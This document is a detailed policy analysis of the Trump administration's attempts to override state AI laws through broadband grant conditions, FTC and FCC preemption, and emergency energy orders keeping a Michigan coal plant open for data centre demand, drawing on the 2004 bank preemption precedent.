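In November, California accepted $1.4 billion of BEAD money while disputing the terms. The dispute involved different laws and different money from the AI condition. Consumer advocates and telecom lawyers had urged the state to refuse the money, fearing the terms would effectively cancel its net neutrality law, which stops internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic. Neenan (2026) reported in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* that the state also wanted to keep enforcing its "carrier of last resort" rules, which make certain phone companies serve anyone in their area who asks.

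The $1.4 billion was for building networks, and section 5(a) does not restrict that kind of funding. A condition about how internet providers treat their customers is also much easier to connect to a broadband grant than a condition about AI developers, so a ruling for the government on one condition would not settle whether the other is legal.

California's utility regulator told the Commerce Department in a letter that the terms were vague and did not override state law. The administration gave the letter little weight, according to *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026). Taking the money and arguing later is roughly what Conway had predicted when he said that states have usually accepted conditions they dislike but can tolerate.

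### Which states feel the pressure

Delay alone gives a state little reason to repeal an AI law, because NTIA has held back non-deployment money from every state, including those with no such law. In May, Colorado replaced the one law that Trump had named, but in September it was still waiting for guidance, like the other states.

The uncertainty probably matters more to legislators who have not yet passed a law. They cannot know whether a bill would cost their state money, so a cautious legislator may narrow it or drop it. Bullock thought that the prospect of losing BEAD money, or waiting years for it, could discourage some states even if they would eventually win in court. Levin similarly suggested that states might choose not to fight in court so that they could be paid sooner.

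A state also has little to challenge yet, because NTIA has not published an AI condition. A judge might well dismiss a suit filed now as premature. McConnell let the states sue before they had lost any money because the Transportation Department had already put its condition into grant agreements.

The Illinois legislature passed its frontier AI bill, SB 315, even though the state was still waiting for final approval of its BEAD construction plan. At the June hearing, Representative Nanette Barragán found it hard to believe it was a coincidence that the last two states without approval, California and Illinois, were among the most Democratic. Roth denied that anyone had told her to slow California's application, and nobody at the hearing produced evidence that AI laws were the reason for the delays.

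Poorer rural states have more to lose because the formula favours places with many unserved homes. West Virginia's 2023 allocation of about $1.2 billion was nearly $700 per resident, compared with less than $50 per resident in both California and New York. California has less than half a billion dollars of its allocation left after its construction grant, and its annual state budget is over $300 billion. West Virginia would find it much harder to replace its share from its own taxes.

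Bullock quotes conservative commentators Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who argued during the 2025 moratorium debate that small conservative states need BEAD money, while California and New York "can afford to take a pass". He adds that politicians in Democratic states can gain from fighting Trump over popular AI laws, while those in Republican states have reasons to avoid fighting him.

California's decision in November suggests that even a rich state is reluctant to give up $1.4 billion, though it could accept the money without promising anything about AI. But the threat of losing broadband money is weakest in the states with the frontier AI laws that Trump's advisers are most likely to oppose. It is more likely to stop a new bill in a state such as West Virginia than to make California repeal SB 53.

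## Two federal agencies told to override state AI laws

In two other sections of the December 2025 order, Trump tried to override state AI laws, which stay in force even if a state loses a federal grant, through agencies that regulate businesses nationwide. He told the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to AI models' "truthful outputs". He told the FCC, which regulates communications by wire, radio and satellite, to consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.

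Almost a year later, the FTC has a draft, and the FCC does not appear to have begun. Federal agencies can override state law. In 2004 a bank regulator overrode a whole class of state mortgage laws, but it had a much stronger legal basis than either commission has for AI.

### How the FTC finds a conflict

The FTC released its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on July 1. The commission, which has five seats, voted 2-0 to publish it for comment.

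The legal basis is section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive" practices. Under a test the commission set out in 1983, a company's claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something likely to affect their choices. The FTC has already applied section 5 to companies that exaggerated what their AI products could do, including one that sold a chatbot as a substitute for a lawyer.

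In those cases the FTC objected to what a company had said about its product. The new proposal also covers how a company designs a model. According to the law firm Steptoe, the FTC reasons that AI companies market their systems as tools for solving problems, which leads customers to believe, openly or by implication, that a system will give the best output that technology and resources allow. Customers therefore expect accuracy unless the company tells them otherwise. The FTC thinks a company is probably deceiving customers if it deliberately steers the system towards some other goal without telling them.

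The FTC argues that the company's motive makes no difference, whether it is acting on its own politics, responding to public pressure or obeying a state law. In the agency's view, complying with state law is no defence to a federal deception charge, and section 5 preempts any state law that requires an AI company to deceive its customers, because the two conflict.

Under the proposal, a company does not break section 5 if its model hallucinates, meaning it invents a fact because of technical limitations, though the company could still break it by misstating how often this happens. The FTC also exempts limits that companies impose for cybersecurity and refusals to produce material that the First Amendment does not protect.

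The FTC's main example of a state law that causes the problem is Colorado's. By July the state had replaced the version that Trump criticised, so the FTC also objected to the new one. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the FTC objects because developers might still be liable when customers use their products to discriminate, and might alter a model's output to reduce that risk. But the FTC's preemption argument depends on the law requiring developers to deceive people, and the risk of liability does not require them to do that.

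### A hiring tool with and without disclosure

Suppose a developer sells employers a tool that predicts how well applicants will do a job and recommends the top quarter. An employer runs it on 500 men and 500 women, and it recommends 150 men and 100 women. The developer, worried about a state discrimination law, then adjusts the tool to recommend equal numbers of men and women. It now recommends 125 of each, so 25 men lose a recommendation and 25 women with lower predicted scores gain one.

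If the developer advertises that the tool "finds your best candidates" and does not mention the adjustment, the FTC has a plausible case. The employer thinks it is getting the 250 applicants with the highest predicted scores, but 25 of the people on its list are there because of the adjustment. Most employers would want to know that before paying for the tool.

Now suppose the developer puts a notice on every page of results that says, "This tool ranks applicants by predicted performance, then equalises recommendations between men and women to comply with state law." The employer still gets 125 men and 125 women, but it knows why and can ask for the original scores or buy a different product. The developer has complied with the state law without deceiving its customer, so the two laws no longer conflict.

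Bilal Sayyed, who directed the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, makes this objection in detail in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (2026). He points out that deception is a mismatch between what a company tells people and what it does, and that the FTC accepts that a good disclosure can change what people expect. There would be a true conflict only if a state law required the adjustment and also prevented the developer from disclosing it. The FTC has not identified such a law.

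The FTC sets a demanding standard for disclosure. Arnold & Porter note that a line buried in the terms of service would not be enough, and that a single notice might not be either if later advertising contradicts it. The firm also asks whether a developer could simply say that its outputs comply with anti-discrimination law, or would have to explain each adjustment. If adequate disclosure were nearly impossible, the FTC could argue that the state law is an obstacle to the purpose of section 5, even though a company could technically obey both. Disclosure seems unlikely to be that difficult for a hiring tool, because it takes only one sentence.

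The example also assumes that the tool's original predictions were right. If the developer had trained it on records from managers who underrated women, the adjustment might make the recommendations more accurate. The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), writing with about 20 other attorneys general, argues that companies routinely correct biases in their data to improve their products.

Federal employment law offers a better objection to this adjustment than section 5 does. Since 1991 it has barred employers from altering the results of employment tests on the basis of race or sex. If a court treated the tool as an employment test, the adjustment would be illegal even if the employer gave notice. That argument would work only against a state law that required equal results, which Colorado's did not.

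### Who supported the proposal and who opposed it

The comment period closed on July 31. In *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, welcomes the proposal as an "important step" and asks the FTC to go further. It wants AI companies to tell users when an answer relies heavily on state media from countries such as China, Russia or Iran. That would give AI companies a new federal duty, although the policy began as an attempt to lighten their burden.

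NetChoice (2026), a trade association whose members include xAI, supports Trump's campaign against state AI laws and praises the FTC for confirming that existing law covers deceptive AI products. But it tells the agency that non-binding guidance cannot preempt state laws. A company that stopped obeying a state law because of the statement would have no defence when the state sued, and one that kept obeying it might face an FTC investigation. NetChoice therefore wants protection from section 5 for companies that follow state law in good faith and disclose it. If the FTC agreed, it would remove most of the conflict on which its own preemption argument rests.

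NetChoice also notes that the Justice Department did not argue preemption when it joined xAI's case against Colorado. Federal lawyers had a strong reason to use the FTC Act against the state's AI law if they thought a judge would accept the argument.

Opponents disputed both the legal theory and the facts behind it. In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), EPIC argues that reasonable consumers expect companies to obey the law, including state civil rights law. On that view, someone who applies for a flat through a screening service would be surprised if it ignored discrimination rules, not if it followed them. EPIC cites polling in which 75 per cent of people supported making companies prove that AI used for decisions on jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate. The polling measures what people want from the law more than what they believe about a product, but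 the FTC has no survey of consumers' expectations.

Sayyed criticizes the FTC's evidence. The FTC cites a report that users accept AI answers unchecked more than 90 per cent of the time. He replies that this may show that people rely on the answers, but it does not show what they think developers trained the models to do. The FTC bases its suggestion that companies secretly train models to distort facts mainly on one news story about remarks by an Anthropic employee. He also thinks that some of the slogans the FTC quotes, such as "Like an expert in your pocket", are the kind of vague boasting that it normally ignores.

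The broadest criticism came from Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, three groups that campaign on free expression and digital rights, in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026). They argue that a developer has to make choices about a model's behaviour, so there is no neutral version for "steering" to depart from. They also regard those choices as protected speech. To show the danger, they imagine a federal agency telling newspapers that readers expect the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or print a disclaimer.

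xAI relied on much the same premise when it sued Colorado. If judges accept it, the FTC will find it as hard as the states do to control what models produce. The commission could answer that it is only policing misleading sales claims, which the First Amendment does not protect. That answer works for a false advertisement. It works less well when the agency decides which of a developer's goals count as distortions.

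The FTC's examples make this worse. They include correcting "historical injustices", promoting "equity" and avoiding disparate impact, all goals associated with the political left. The three groups point out that the FTC took no action when xAI's Grok, after an update, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. They add that a future commission could use the same theory against models whose answers on climate science or vaccines it disliked.

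Several groups that usually oppose regulation were also uneasy. R Street, a free-market think tank, warned against "algorithmic speech policing" by the federal government and urged the FTC to focus on states that interfere with interstate commerce. The Cato Institute agreed with the FTC that some state AI laws raise free speech problems but asked it to be restrained about its own powers.

The FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version of the statement yet. *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026), an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of technology regulation, records that the agency was processing the comments after July 31.

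### When an agency can override a state

A federal agency can override state law only if Congress has given it authority over the subject and it uses that authority to take an action with the force of law.

In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled against the FCC for overriding states without authority from Congress. The FCC had told states how to calculate the declining value of telephone equipment when they set local phone rates, because it believed a uniform method would serve national policy. But Congress had left local rates to the states, and the Court said that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress gives it some, even if it has a good policy reason for wanting uniformity.

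Two product safety cases show why the form of an agency's action matters. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a woman injured in a 1987 Honda argued that the car should have had an airbag. The Transportation Department had issued a binding safety standard that deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint, so that airbags would be introduced gradually. The Supreme Court held that the federal standard overrode her claim because the claim would have interfered with that standard's purpose.

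In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a Vermont musician who lost part of her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug sued over its warning label. The Food and Drug Administration had written, in the introduction to a rule about labels, that federal approval preempted lawsuits of this kind. The Supreme Court gave that view no weight because the agency had not given the states a chance to comment on it and because it contradicted what Congress had intended. Unlike the FDA, the FTC has asked for comments, but it too is offering an opinion about preemption.

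The three groups opposing the FTC found an even closer precedent. In 2005 the FCC issued a policy statement with four principles for an open internet, and noted that it was not adopting rules. Three years later it found that the cable company Comcast had violated federal internet policy by interfering with file-sharing traffic, and ordered the company to make disclosures and show that it had stopped. A federal appeals court threw out the order in 2010 because the FCC could not connect the order to any duty Congress had given the agency. The judges wrote that policy statements "are not delegations of regulatory authority".

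The FTC could try to write a binding rule. Congress lets it define specific unfair or deceptive practices through a slow procedure that includes advance notice and hearings. A court upheld one such rule in 1985, although the rule banned ways of collecting debts that some states allowed. Sayyed thinks the agency must use this procedure to impose binding obligations. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF think that even a rule would fail, because the "major questions" doctrine requires clear permission from Congress for something as important as a national standard for AI output, and a ban on deceptive practices doesn't provide it.

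A proper rule against a particular deception would have a reasonable chance in court. For instance, the FTC might require companies that sell hiring software to disclose adjustments for sex or race. But such a rule would leave state discrimination laws in place, because a developer could comply with both by adjusting its tool and disclosing the adjustment.

Months before the proposal appeared, TechFreedom (2026), a libertarian-leaning technology policy group, raised the related problem that the FTC appeared to have no AI case law to summarise in a policy statement. The FTC's best-known policy statements summarised principles that the commission and the courts had already worked out in decided cases. But neither a court, the commission nor its in-house judge appears to have ruled on the merits of any of the FTC's AI cases, so the FTC could only predict how older principles might apply.

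### The FCC's disclosure standard

Trump did not specify what developers would have to report under the FCC's standard, to whom or how often. Presumably the standard would overlap with state laws that make developers publish safety protocols or describe their training data. If the standard were valid and required less than those laws, a developer could make the federal disclosure and ignore any conflicting state requirement.

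FCC chairman Brendan Carr was interested in overriding state AI laws before Trump signed the order. Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025) reported in September that he was exploring whether the commission could block "heavy handed" laws, and that experts doubted it could. On September 30, the commission issued two notices about state and local barriers to building communications networks. According to Regulatory Oversight, both mentioned AI laws as a possible barrier, although the notice on wired networks discussed them in only one sentence.

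In response to that sentence, attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia told the commission in December that it should not issue any ruling against state AI laws (State attorneys general, 2025). The states included Tennessee and Utah, both Republican-led.

The notices were about building networks, and the disclosure standard would need its own proceeding. FedScoop reported that when Carr was asked about the order in early 2026, he said "We're going to initiate a proceeding" and that the commission was "open-minded on where that goes". His deadline depends on the Commerce Department's missing list of onerous state laws. He could start without the list, but he does not appear to have opened the proceeding.

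Lawrence Spiwak, who heads the Phoenix Center, a free-market think tank that specialises in telecommunications, supports federal preemption of state AI laws but doubts that the FCC has the authority to provide it. The difficulty is that the Communications Act, the commission's governing statute, gives it power over communication by wire and radio and over the companies that carry it. People often reach AI models through the internet, but they reach their banks that way too, and the FCC does not regulate banks. The act does let the commission override state laws that prevent companies from offering telecommunications services, but a law about an AI developer's safety plan does not prevent them from doing so.

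Public Knowledge's *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* points out that the FCC has never claimed authority over AI, and argues that the agency's classification of broadband weakens its case for overriding state AI laws. In 2018 the FCC classified broadband as an "information service", which it has little power to regulate. It also repealed its net neutrality rules and tried to stop states from adopting their own. A federal appeals court upheld the repeal in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019) but struck down the general ban on state rules, because the FCC could not block states in an area where it had given up its own power to regulate. California's net neutrality law is still in force partly for that reason.

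The FCC has even less power over AI developers than it had over broadband companies. If Carr persuaded a court that the commission can regulate AI models, a later chairman could use that power to demand far more disclosure than any state now does. That gives people who want lighter AI rules a good reason to prefer that Congress settle the matter.

### The bank rule of 2004

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bureau of the Treasury Department, charters and supervises national banks. North Carolina passed a broad law against predatory mortgage lending in 1999, and other states passed similar laws in the years that followed. These laws restricted expensive home loans with terms that could trap a borrower, such as large penalties for repaying early, a huge final payment, or monthly payments so low that the debt grew. Some also required lenders to check that a borrower could afford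 the loan.

In August 2003 the Comptroller proposed a rule to free national banks from laws of this kind. After public comment, he issued the final version in January 2004, and it took effect on February 12. The rule exempted national banks from state laws that would "obstruct, impair, or condition" their power to make home loans. It listed many examples, including licensing requirements, required disclosures and limits on loan terms. States' general laws on matters such as contracts, crime and property still applied to national banks.

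The Comptroller replaced the state laws with two federal prohibitions. National banks could not make a loan based mainly on what they could recover by seizing the home, without regard to whether the borrower could repay. They also could not use practices that were unfair or deceptive under section 5 of the FTC Act, which the FTC now cites against state AI laws. The Comptroller preempted the state laws under banking statutes and then used section 5 to set a minimum standard for banks.

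Those statutes gave the Comptroller a much better case than the FTC or the FCC has. Congress had authorised national banks to make real estate loans subject to whatever restrictions he set "by regulation or order". Courts had also protected national banks from state interference since the nineteenth century, and he acted through a regulation that had the force of law. The states still argued that he had read his powers too broadly.

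### What the courts and Congress changed

Wachovia, a national bank, owned a mortgage company registered with Michigan's financial regulator. After the company became a direct subsidiary of the bank in 2003, it gave up the registration and claimed that only the Comptroller could supervise it. Michigan's commissioner, Linda Watters, disagreed. In *Watters v. Wachovia Bank* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled for the bank by 5 votes to 3. The majority reasoned that states could not license or inspect a national bank's own mortgage business, and that the same protection applied when the bank ran the business through a subsidiary.

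The majority relied on the National Bank Act itself and saw no need to decide how much deference the Comptroller's regulation on subsidiaries deserved, so the case strengthened agency power less than the result suggests. The three dissenters thought Congress had never exempted subsidiaries, which are separate, state-chartered companies, and that the agency could not exempt them on its own.

Two years later the Comptroller lost a case that began in 2005, when New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, asked several national banks for lending records because public data suggested that minority borrowers were paying higher interest rates. The Comptroller and a banking association sued to stop him. They relied on another regulation from January 2004, which gave the Comptroller sole power to enforce even the state laws that still applied to national banks.

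In *Cuomo v. Clearing House* (2009), named after Spitzer's successor, the Court rejected the Comptroller's reading 5 to 4. A state could sue a national bank for breaking a valid state law, but it could not inspect the bank's books as a supervisor would or demand records on its own authority. The Comptroller lost even though courts still applied Chevron deference, which the FTC and the FCC can no longer rely on.

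Congress intervened in 2010, after the financial crisis, with the Dodd-Frank Act. It made four main changes to the Comptroller's powers:

- A state consumer finance law gives way only if it discriminates against national banks, if it "prevents or significantly interferes with" their powers, or if another federal statute preempts it.
- The Comptroller has to decide case by case, looking at the effect of a particular state law, and must have substantial evidence for the decision.
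- Subsidiaries of national banks have to obey state law, which reversed the result in *Watters*.
- States can go to court to enforce the laws that still apply, as the Court had held in *Cuomo*.

Congress also told judges to give the Comptroller's opinion on preemption only as much weight as its reasoning deserves. So even a regulator with clear statutory power over an industry can no longer override whole categories of state consumer finance laws, as the Comptroller did in 2004. The FTC is trying to override a whole category of state AI laws with a much weaker statute.

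### What happened to the loans

Economists have used the 2004 rule as a natural experiment because it freed national banks from strict state mortgage laws, while other lenders still had to obey them. In states without such laws, the rule made little difference. If national banks' loans became riskier after 2004 mainly in the states with strict laws, and by more than their competitors' loans did, the rule is a likely cause.

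Ding, Quercia, Reid and colleagues (2012) made this comparison in *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws on the Foreclosure Crisis*. They found that, in states with strong laws, default risk rose more on loans from lenders the rule had exempted from state law than on loans from lenders still subject to it. Comparing the two groups helps separate the rule's effect from the general decline in lending standards during the housing boom, although different types of lenders may have responded to the boom differently.

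In *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust*, a 2014 working paper, Marco Di Maggio and Amir Kermani compared counties within states that had strict laws, setting the tenth where national banks were most important against the tenth where they were least important. They estimated that the rule increased annual lending by 11 per cent in the first group relative to the second. House prices rose faster in the first group, and employment in businesses that serve local customers grew by about 2 per cent. Lending, house prices and employment then fell sharply.

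Di Maggio and Kermani found that the extra credit lowered the share of borrowers who fell behind on their mortgages during the boom, probably because people in trouble could refinance or sell at a profit. The share rose once the bust came. An official who reviewed the rule in 2005, before the bust, could have concluded that it was helping borrowers.

Preempting state law for national banks also changed the behaviour of lenders that the Comptroller did not regulate. In *Partial Deregulation and Competition* (2019), Di Maggio, Kermani and Sanket Korgaonkar found that national banks in the strict states began making more loans with penalties for early repayment. They also found that where national banks had a large share of the market, competitors still bound by the state laws made more use of risky features that those laws did not restrict, such as letting borrowers put off repaying the principal.

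The rule was probably a minor cause of the mortgage crisis. By the Comptroller's own count, national banks and their subsidiaries made only about a tenth of subprime loans, which go to borrowers with poor credit. Independent mortgage companies, which the rule did not cover, made many of the worst. The studies support the narrower conclusion that some state laws had limited risky lending by national banks, which lent more riskily once those laws no longer applied to them.

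## Emergency energy powers used to supply AI data centres

Congress gave the Energy Secretary the power to order electricity plants to run in an emergency, though it never clearly gave the FTC or the FCC power over AI models. Energy Secretary Chris Wright has used his emergency power since May 2025 to stop a Michigan company from closing an old coal plant. Since August 2025 he has cited the electricity needs of AI data centres as one of his reasons.

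### The energy emergency of January 2025

Trump declared a national energy emergency on January 20, 2025. In the White House's *Executive Order 14156* (2025), he called the country's energy supply "far too inadequate" and told agencies to increase it using any lawful emergency powers they had. They had 30 days to list energy projects that might qualify for emergency treatment under the rules protecting waterways and endangered species. The order's definition of energy covered coal, oil, gas, uranium and hydropower but left out wind and solar.

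The order does not mention AI by name. It comes closest in a warning about high demand for energy "to power the next generation of technology". E&E News' *Trump ‘energy emergency’ centers on tech boom, national defense* described technology as one of the order's two main concerns. Trump also wrote at length about high prices, hostile foreign powers and state policies he disliked. He said the problems were worst in the Northeast and on the West Coast, neither of which includes Michigan.

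Issued in April, the White House's *Executive Order 14262* (2025) attributes an "unprecedented surge in electricity demand" partly to AI data centres. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), Trump also told Wright to speed up the process for issuing emergency orders under the Federal Power Act, the main federal statute on electricity.

A national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and Trump renewed the energy emergency in a notice of January 12, 2026, listed in the Federal Register. But Energy Secretary Wright did not need the declaration to keep a coal plant open, because the Federal Power Act lets him decide for himself whether an emergency exists.

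### What section 202(c) allows

Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the energy secretary can order a company to generate or deliver electricity during a war or an emergency. The emergency may come from a sudden increase in demand, a shortage of electricity or of power plants, or "other causes". If an order might conflict with environmental law, it expires after 90 days, but the secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time while the emergency lasts.

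A company must obey a section 202(c) order, but the act shields it from penalties if doing so makes it break an environmental rule. The order can therefore relax pollution limits. When the secretary uses it on a plant that is about to close, it also overrides any state decision on the closure.

### The closure that Michigan approved

The J.H. Campbell plant in West Olive, Michigan, dates from the 1960s and can produce 1,420 megawatts. Its main owner, Consumers Energy, announced in 2021 that it would close the plant on May 31, 2025, 15 years before the end of its design life. The company bought a 1,200-megawatt gas plant elsewhere in the state to help replace it.

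Michigan's Public Service Commission and the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid across 15 states, both approved the plan. They found that the new sources would more than replace the lost electricity, at lower prices and with less pollution, according to the D.C. Circuit appeals court's later ruling in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026). The Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel to Challenge 6th Unlawful DOE Order* (2026) puts the expected saving for customers at nearly $600 million.

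On May 23, 2025, eight days before the closing date, Wright ordered MISO and Consumers Energy to keep Campbell available until August 21. He set out his reasons again in the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-25-7* (2025), the first renewal:

- The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the grid, had warned that MISO could run short of reserves that summer when demand was high.
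- Several other Michigan plants had closed in recent years.
- Closing Campbell would take away more capacity that operators could call on when they needed it.
- MISO's latest capacity auction had found enough supply but a tighter balance in summer.

AI was not among these reasons until August, when Wright wrote that data centres were "a new and unexpected source of load growth", meaning rising demand on the grid. As evidence, he cited more than twenty AI companies operating in Michigan and Consumers Energy's plan to supply one gigawatt to a large new data centre. The company was also discussing data centre projects that could together need nine gigawatts.

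The number of AI companies, which Wright took from a website's list of the top 21 in the state, is weak evidence because a software firm with an office in Detroit may train its models in Texas. The one-gigawatt project is better evidence, since it alone could use about 70 per cent of Campbell's maximum output, but it was only planned. Campbell sends its electricity to the regional grid, so the order did not reserve any of it for data centres.

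Wright has now renewed the order six times. He repeated the points about AI almost word for word in the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-22*, from May 2026. The latest renewal, on November 13, cites winter storms (Dwyer, 2026, *New federal order keeping Michigan coal plant open cites winter storms*). It runs until February 12, 2027, more than 20 months after the plant's planned closure (Planet Detroit, 2026, *Federal energy officials order Campbell coal plant to keep running through February*).

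Campbell is one of several coal plants that Wright has kept from closing. Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026) lists others in Washington state, Indiana and Colorado.

### Who pays for the plant

Consumers Energy reported $295 million in costs from May 2025 to the end of June 2026, about $22 million a month. The total had passed $300 million by November, according to Walton (2026) in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*.

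Electricity customers will pay most of these costs unless the courts stop the company from recovering them. In August 2025 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) granted the company's request to change MISO's pricing rules (*Order on Complaint*, 2025). The change spreads the costs across MISO's northern and central regions, which cover 11 states and one Canadian province.

The company therefore has little financial reason to fight the orders. It joined the court case to protect its right to recover the money. Customers in Minnesota and Illinois are paying for a plant that their regulators never asked for, and both states have challenged the orders. Wisconsin joined them in opposing the May 2026 renewal (States of Minnesota and Illinois, *Motion to Intervene and Petition for Rehearing*). Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, is separately contesting the cost sharing at FERC, arguing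 that if the orders are unlawful, so are the charges.

### How short of power the Midwest is

The government's argument about reliability is strongest for the years ahead. A 2025 survey by MISO and its member states projected that the region would fall 1.4 gigawatts short of peak summer demand in 2027 and 8.2 gigawatts short in 2030. NERC later put the region at high risk of shortfalls over five years because data centres were raising demand while older plants closed. Fast-track approval for new plants will not help much before 2028, and buyers can wait up to seven years for a large gas turbine. The Department of Energy warned in *Energy Secretary Issues Order to Secure Grid Reliability in Midwest* that outages could increase a hundredfold by 2030 if the country kept closing reliable plants.

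Wright also argues that the government cannot wait for the shortage and then reopen Campbell. Stopping and restarting a coal unit can damage it, and repairs may take 30 to 60 days. Reopening becomes much harder once the owner lays off its workers and starts dismantling the plant. If the forecasts are right, these are serious reasons to delay a closure.

There is less evidence that the region needed Campbell immediately. Wright pointed out that MISO issued alerts for its central region on at least 40 of 69 summer days in 2025 and declared an energy emergency during a winter storm in January 2026. He added that the plant averaged about 520,000 megawatt-hours a month from June to December 2025, roughly half its maximum. But that output does not show that customers would have lost power without the plant, because other plants might have run more. Wright acknowledged that NERC's latest winter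 assessment had put the region at normal risk for 2026. In August 2026, MISO expected to meet demand and keep enough in reserve through spring 2027, according to News From The States.

Consumer and environmental groups argued from the start that the plant was a poor remedy. Public Citizen's *Request for Rehearing of Order No. 202-25-3* (2025), filed with the Sierra Club and others, calls Campbell "old, unreliable, dirty, and expensive". It also notes that MISO already requires utilities to hold spare capacity and runs an auction to fill gaps, that Michigan reviews utilities' long-term plans and checks their capacity every year, and that NERC sets standards and publishes regular assessments. The groups argued that these bodies had examined the closure and let it go ahead.

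### The appeals court ruling

Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and environmental groups challenged the first order in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The Energy Department argued that the law defines an emergency broadly. According to Utility Dive, the department wrote in its brief that the law "does not require imminence or an unexpected development" and that Wright did not have to prepare any particular analysis.

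On September 11, 2026, the court ruled against the department 3-0. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that section 202(c) applies only when a shortage threatens substantial harm and calls for immediate action by the department "in particular, as opposed to by the states".

Pillard based this partly on where Congress put the emergency power. The provisions just before it help states and utilities plan their supplies together, and let them ask FERC to order a connection or a sale of power. She took this placement to mean that the department should step in only as a last resort. For almost a century, states have decided which power plants to build and close. Until 2025, she wrote, the government had used section 202(c) for short crises such as blackouts caused by war or extreme weather. The department's reading would let it choose its preferred power sources in any state and ignore the state's own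 planning.

The ruling makes it difficult to base such orders on AI demand. The act names a "sudden increase in the demand" as one cause, and Wright had called data centre growth unexpected. But he relied on forecasts to 2030, and a state has time to plan for a shortage expected several years ahead.

Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle (2026), in *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running*, called the decision the first blow to the administration's series of coal orders. The decision did not close the plant, because the order the court struck down had expired more than a year earlier and opponents have to challenge each of Wright's later orders separately. By August, Nessel had filed four court petitions.

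In October the department asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Cedar News, *Energy Department Asks Full Court to Rehear Michigan Coal Case*, 2026). States led by West Virginia supported the request, arguing that the panel had limited the department's powers "at a hard moment for the grid" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*). The court does not appear to have answered yet, and its rulings do not normally take formal effect while such a request is pending. In the meantime, Wright issued his seventh order. He cited winter storms, which may have been partly an attempt to fit the ruling, since extreme weather is closer to the kind of crisis Pillard described.

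### Why the orders bound the company at once

Consumers Energy had to change its plans as soon as Energy Secretary Wright signed the first order, while every state law that Trump challenged in December 2025 stayed in force. Wright's order had immediate effect because Congress had already given the secretary power to command a specific company without first proposing a rule, taking public comments or asking a judge.

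The act also favours the government while a dispute continues. Opponents must ask the department to reconsider before they can go to court, and neither step automatically suspends the order. Michigan and the environmental groups asked for rehearing in June 2025. The department let the request lapse in July, which counted as a denial, and did not respond to their arguments until September, according to the Department of Energy's record of the case, *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2025). The first order had expired by then. Because the orders last 90 days, the secretary can nearly always renew them before a court rules.

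### Data centre permits and coal pollution

Trump relied on his general authority to direct federal agencies, not on emergency powers, for Executive Order 14318 on building data centres. He signed it on July 23, 2025, the day he published the AI Action Plan. It covers AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, along with the power lines, plants and other equipment that serve them. It directed agencies to look for projects they could exempt from detailed environmental review, consider simpler permits for building in wetlands and streams, and offer sites on federal land. It also revoked a January 2025 order by Biden, which offered federal land for AI data centres on the expectation that developers would supply them with clean power.

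The July order bound agencies immediately, but it did not give any developer a permit. Companies still have to apply for one, and agencies still have to follow the usual procedure to change a regulation. State and local governments also keep their powers over land use.

The pollution exemptions for coal plants rested on section 112(i)(4) of the Clean Air Act, which lets the president exempt a plant from limits on toxic air pollutants for up to two years at a time. He must determine that the technology to meet the limits is not available and that the exemption serves national security. On April 8, 2025, Trump used this power to exempt nearly 70 coal plants from stricter limits on mercury and other pollutants that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had adopted in 2024. The exemption moved those plants' compliance deadline from July 2027 to July 2029.

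Trump's proclamation justified the exemptions by the need for reliable electricity. He made the link with AI in a separate order on coal, signed the same day, which said coal would be critical to meeting demand from AI data centres. His finding on technology is open to doubt, because the EPA had concluded in 2024 that most coal plants already met the main new limit. The companies received their exemptions without that question being resolved. The EPA repealed the 2024 limits for all coal plants in February 2026, after a rulemaking that took most of a year.

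## 2026: the return of some federal oversight by executive action

In the spring of 2026, while the Justice Department was challenging Colorado's AI law, the White House began restoring some federal oversight of frontier models. Trump had ended mandatory reporting by AI developers on his first day in office. On June 2, 2026, he signed an order inviting developers to show the government their models before release. Ten days later his administration made Anthropic cut off foreigners' access to two models, and in September he signed a voluntary safety agreement with six companies.

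### A model that Anthropic held back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but limited its release because the model was so good at hacking. A model that can find software flaws helps attackers exploit them as much as it helps owners repair them. Anthropic gave access only to a small group of trusted partners, such as big technology companies and banks, so they could look for weaknesses in their own systems. On June 2, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had added another 150 organisations.

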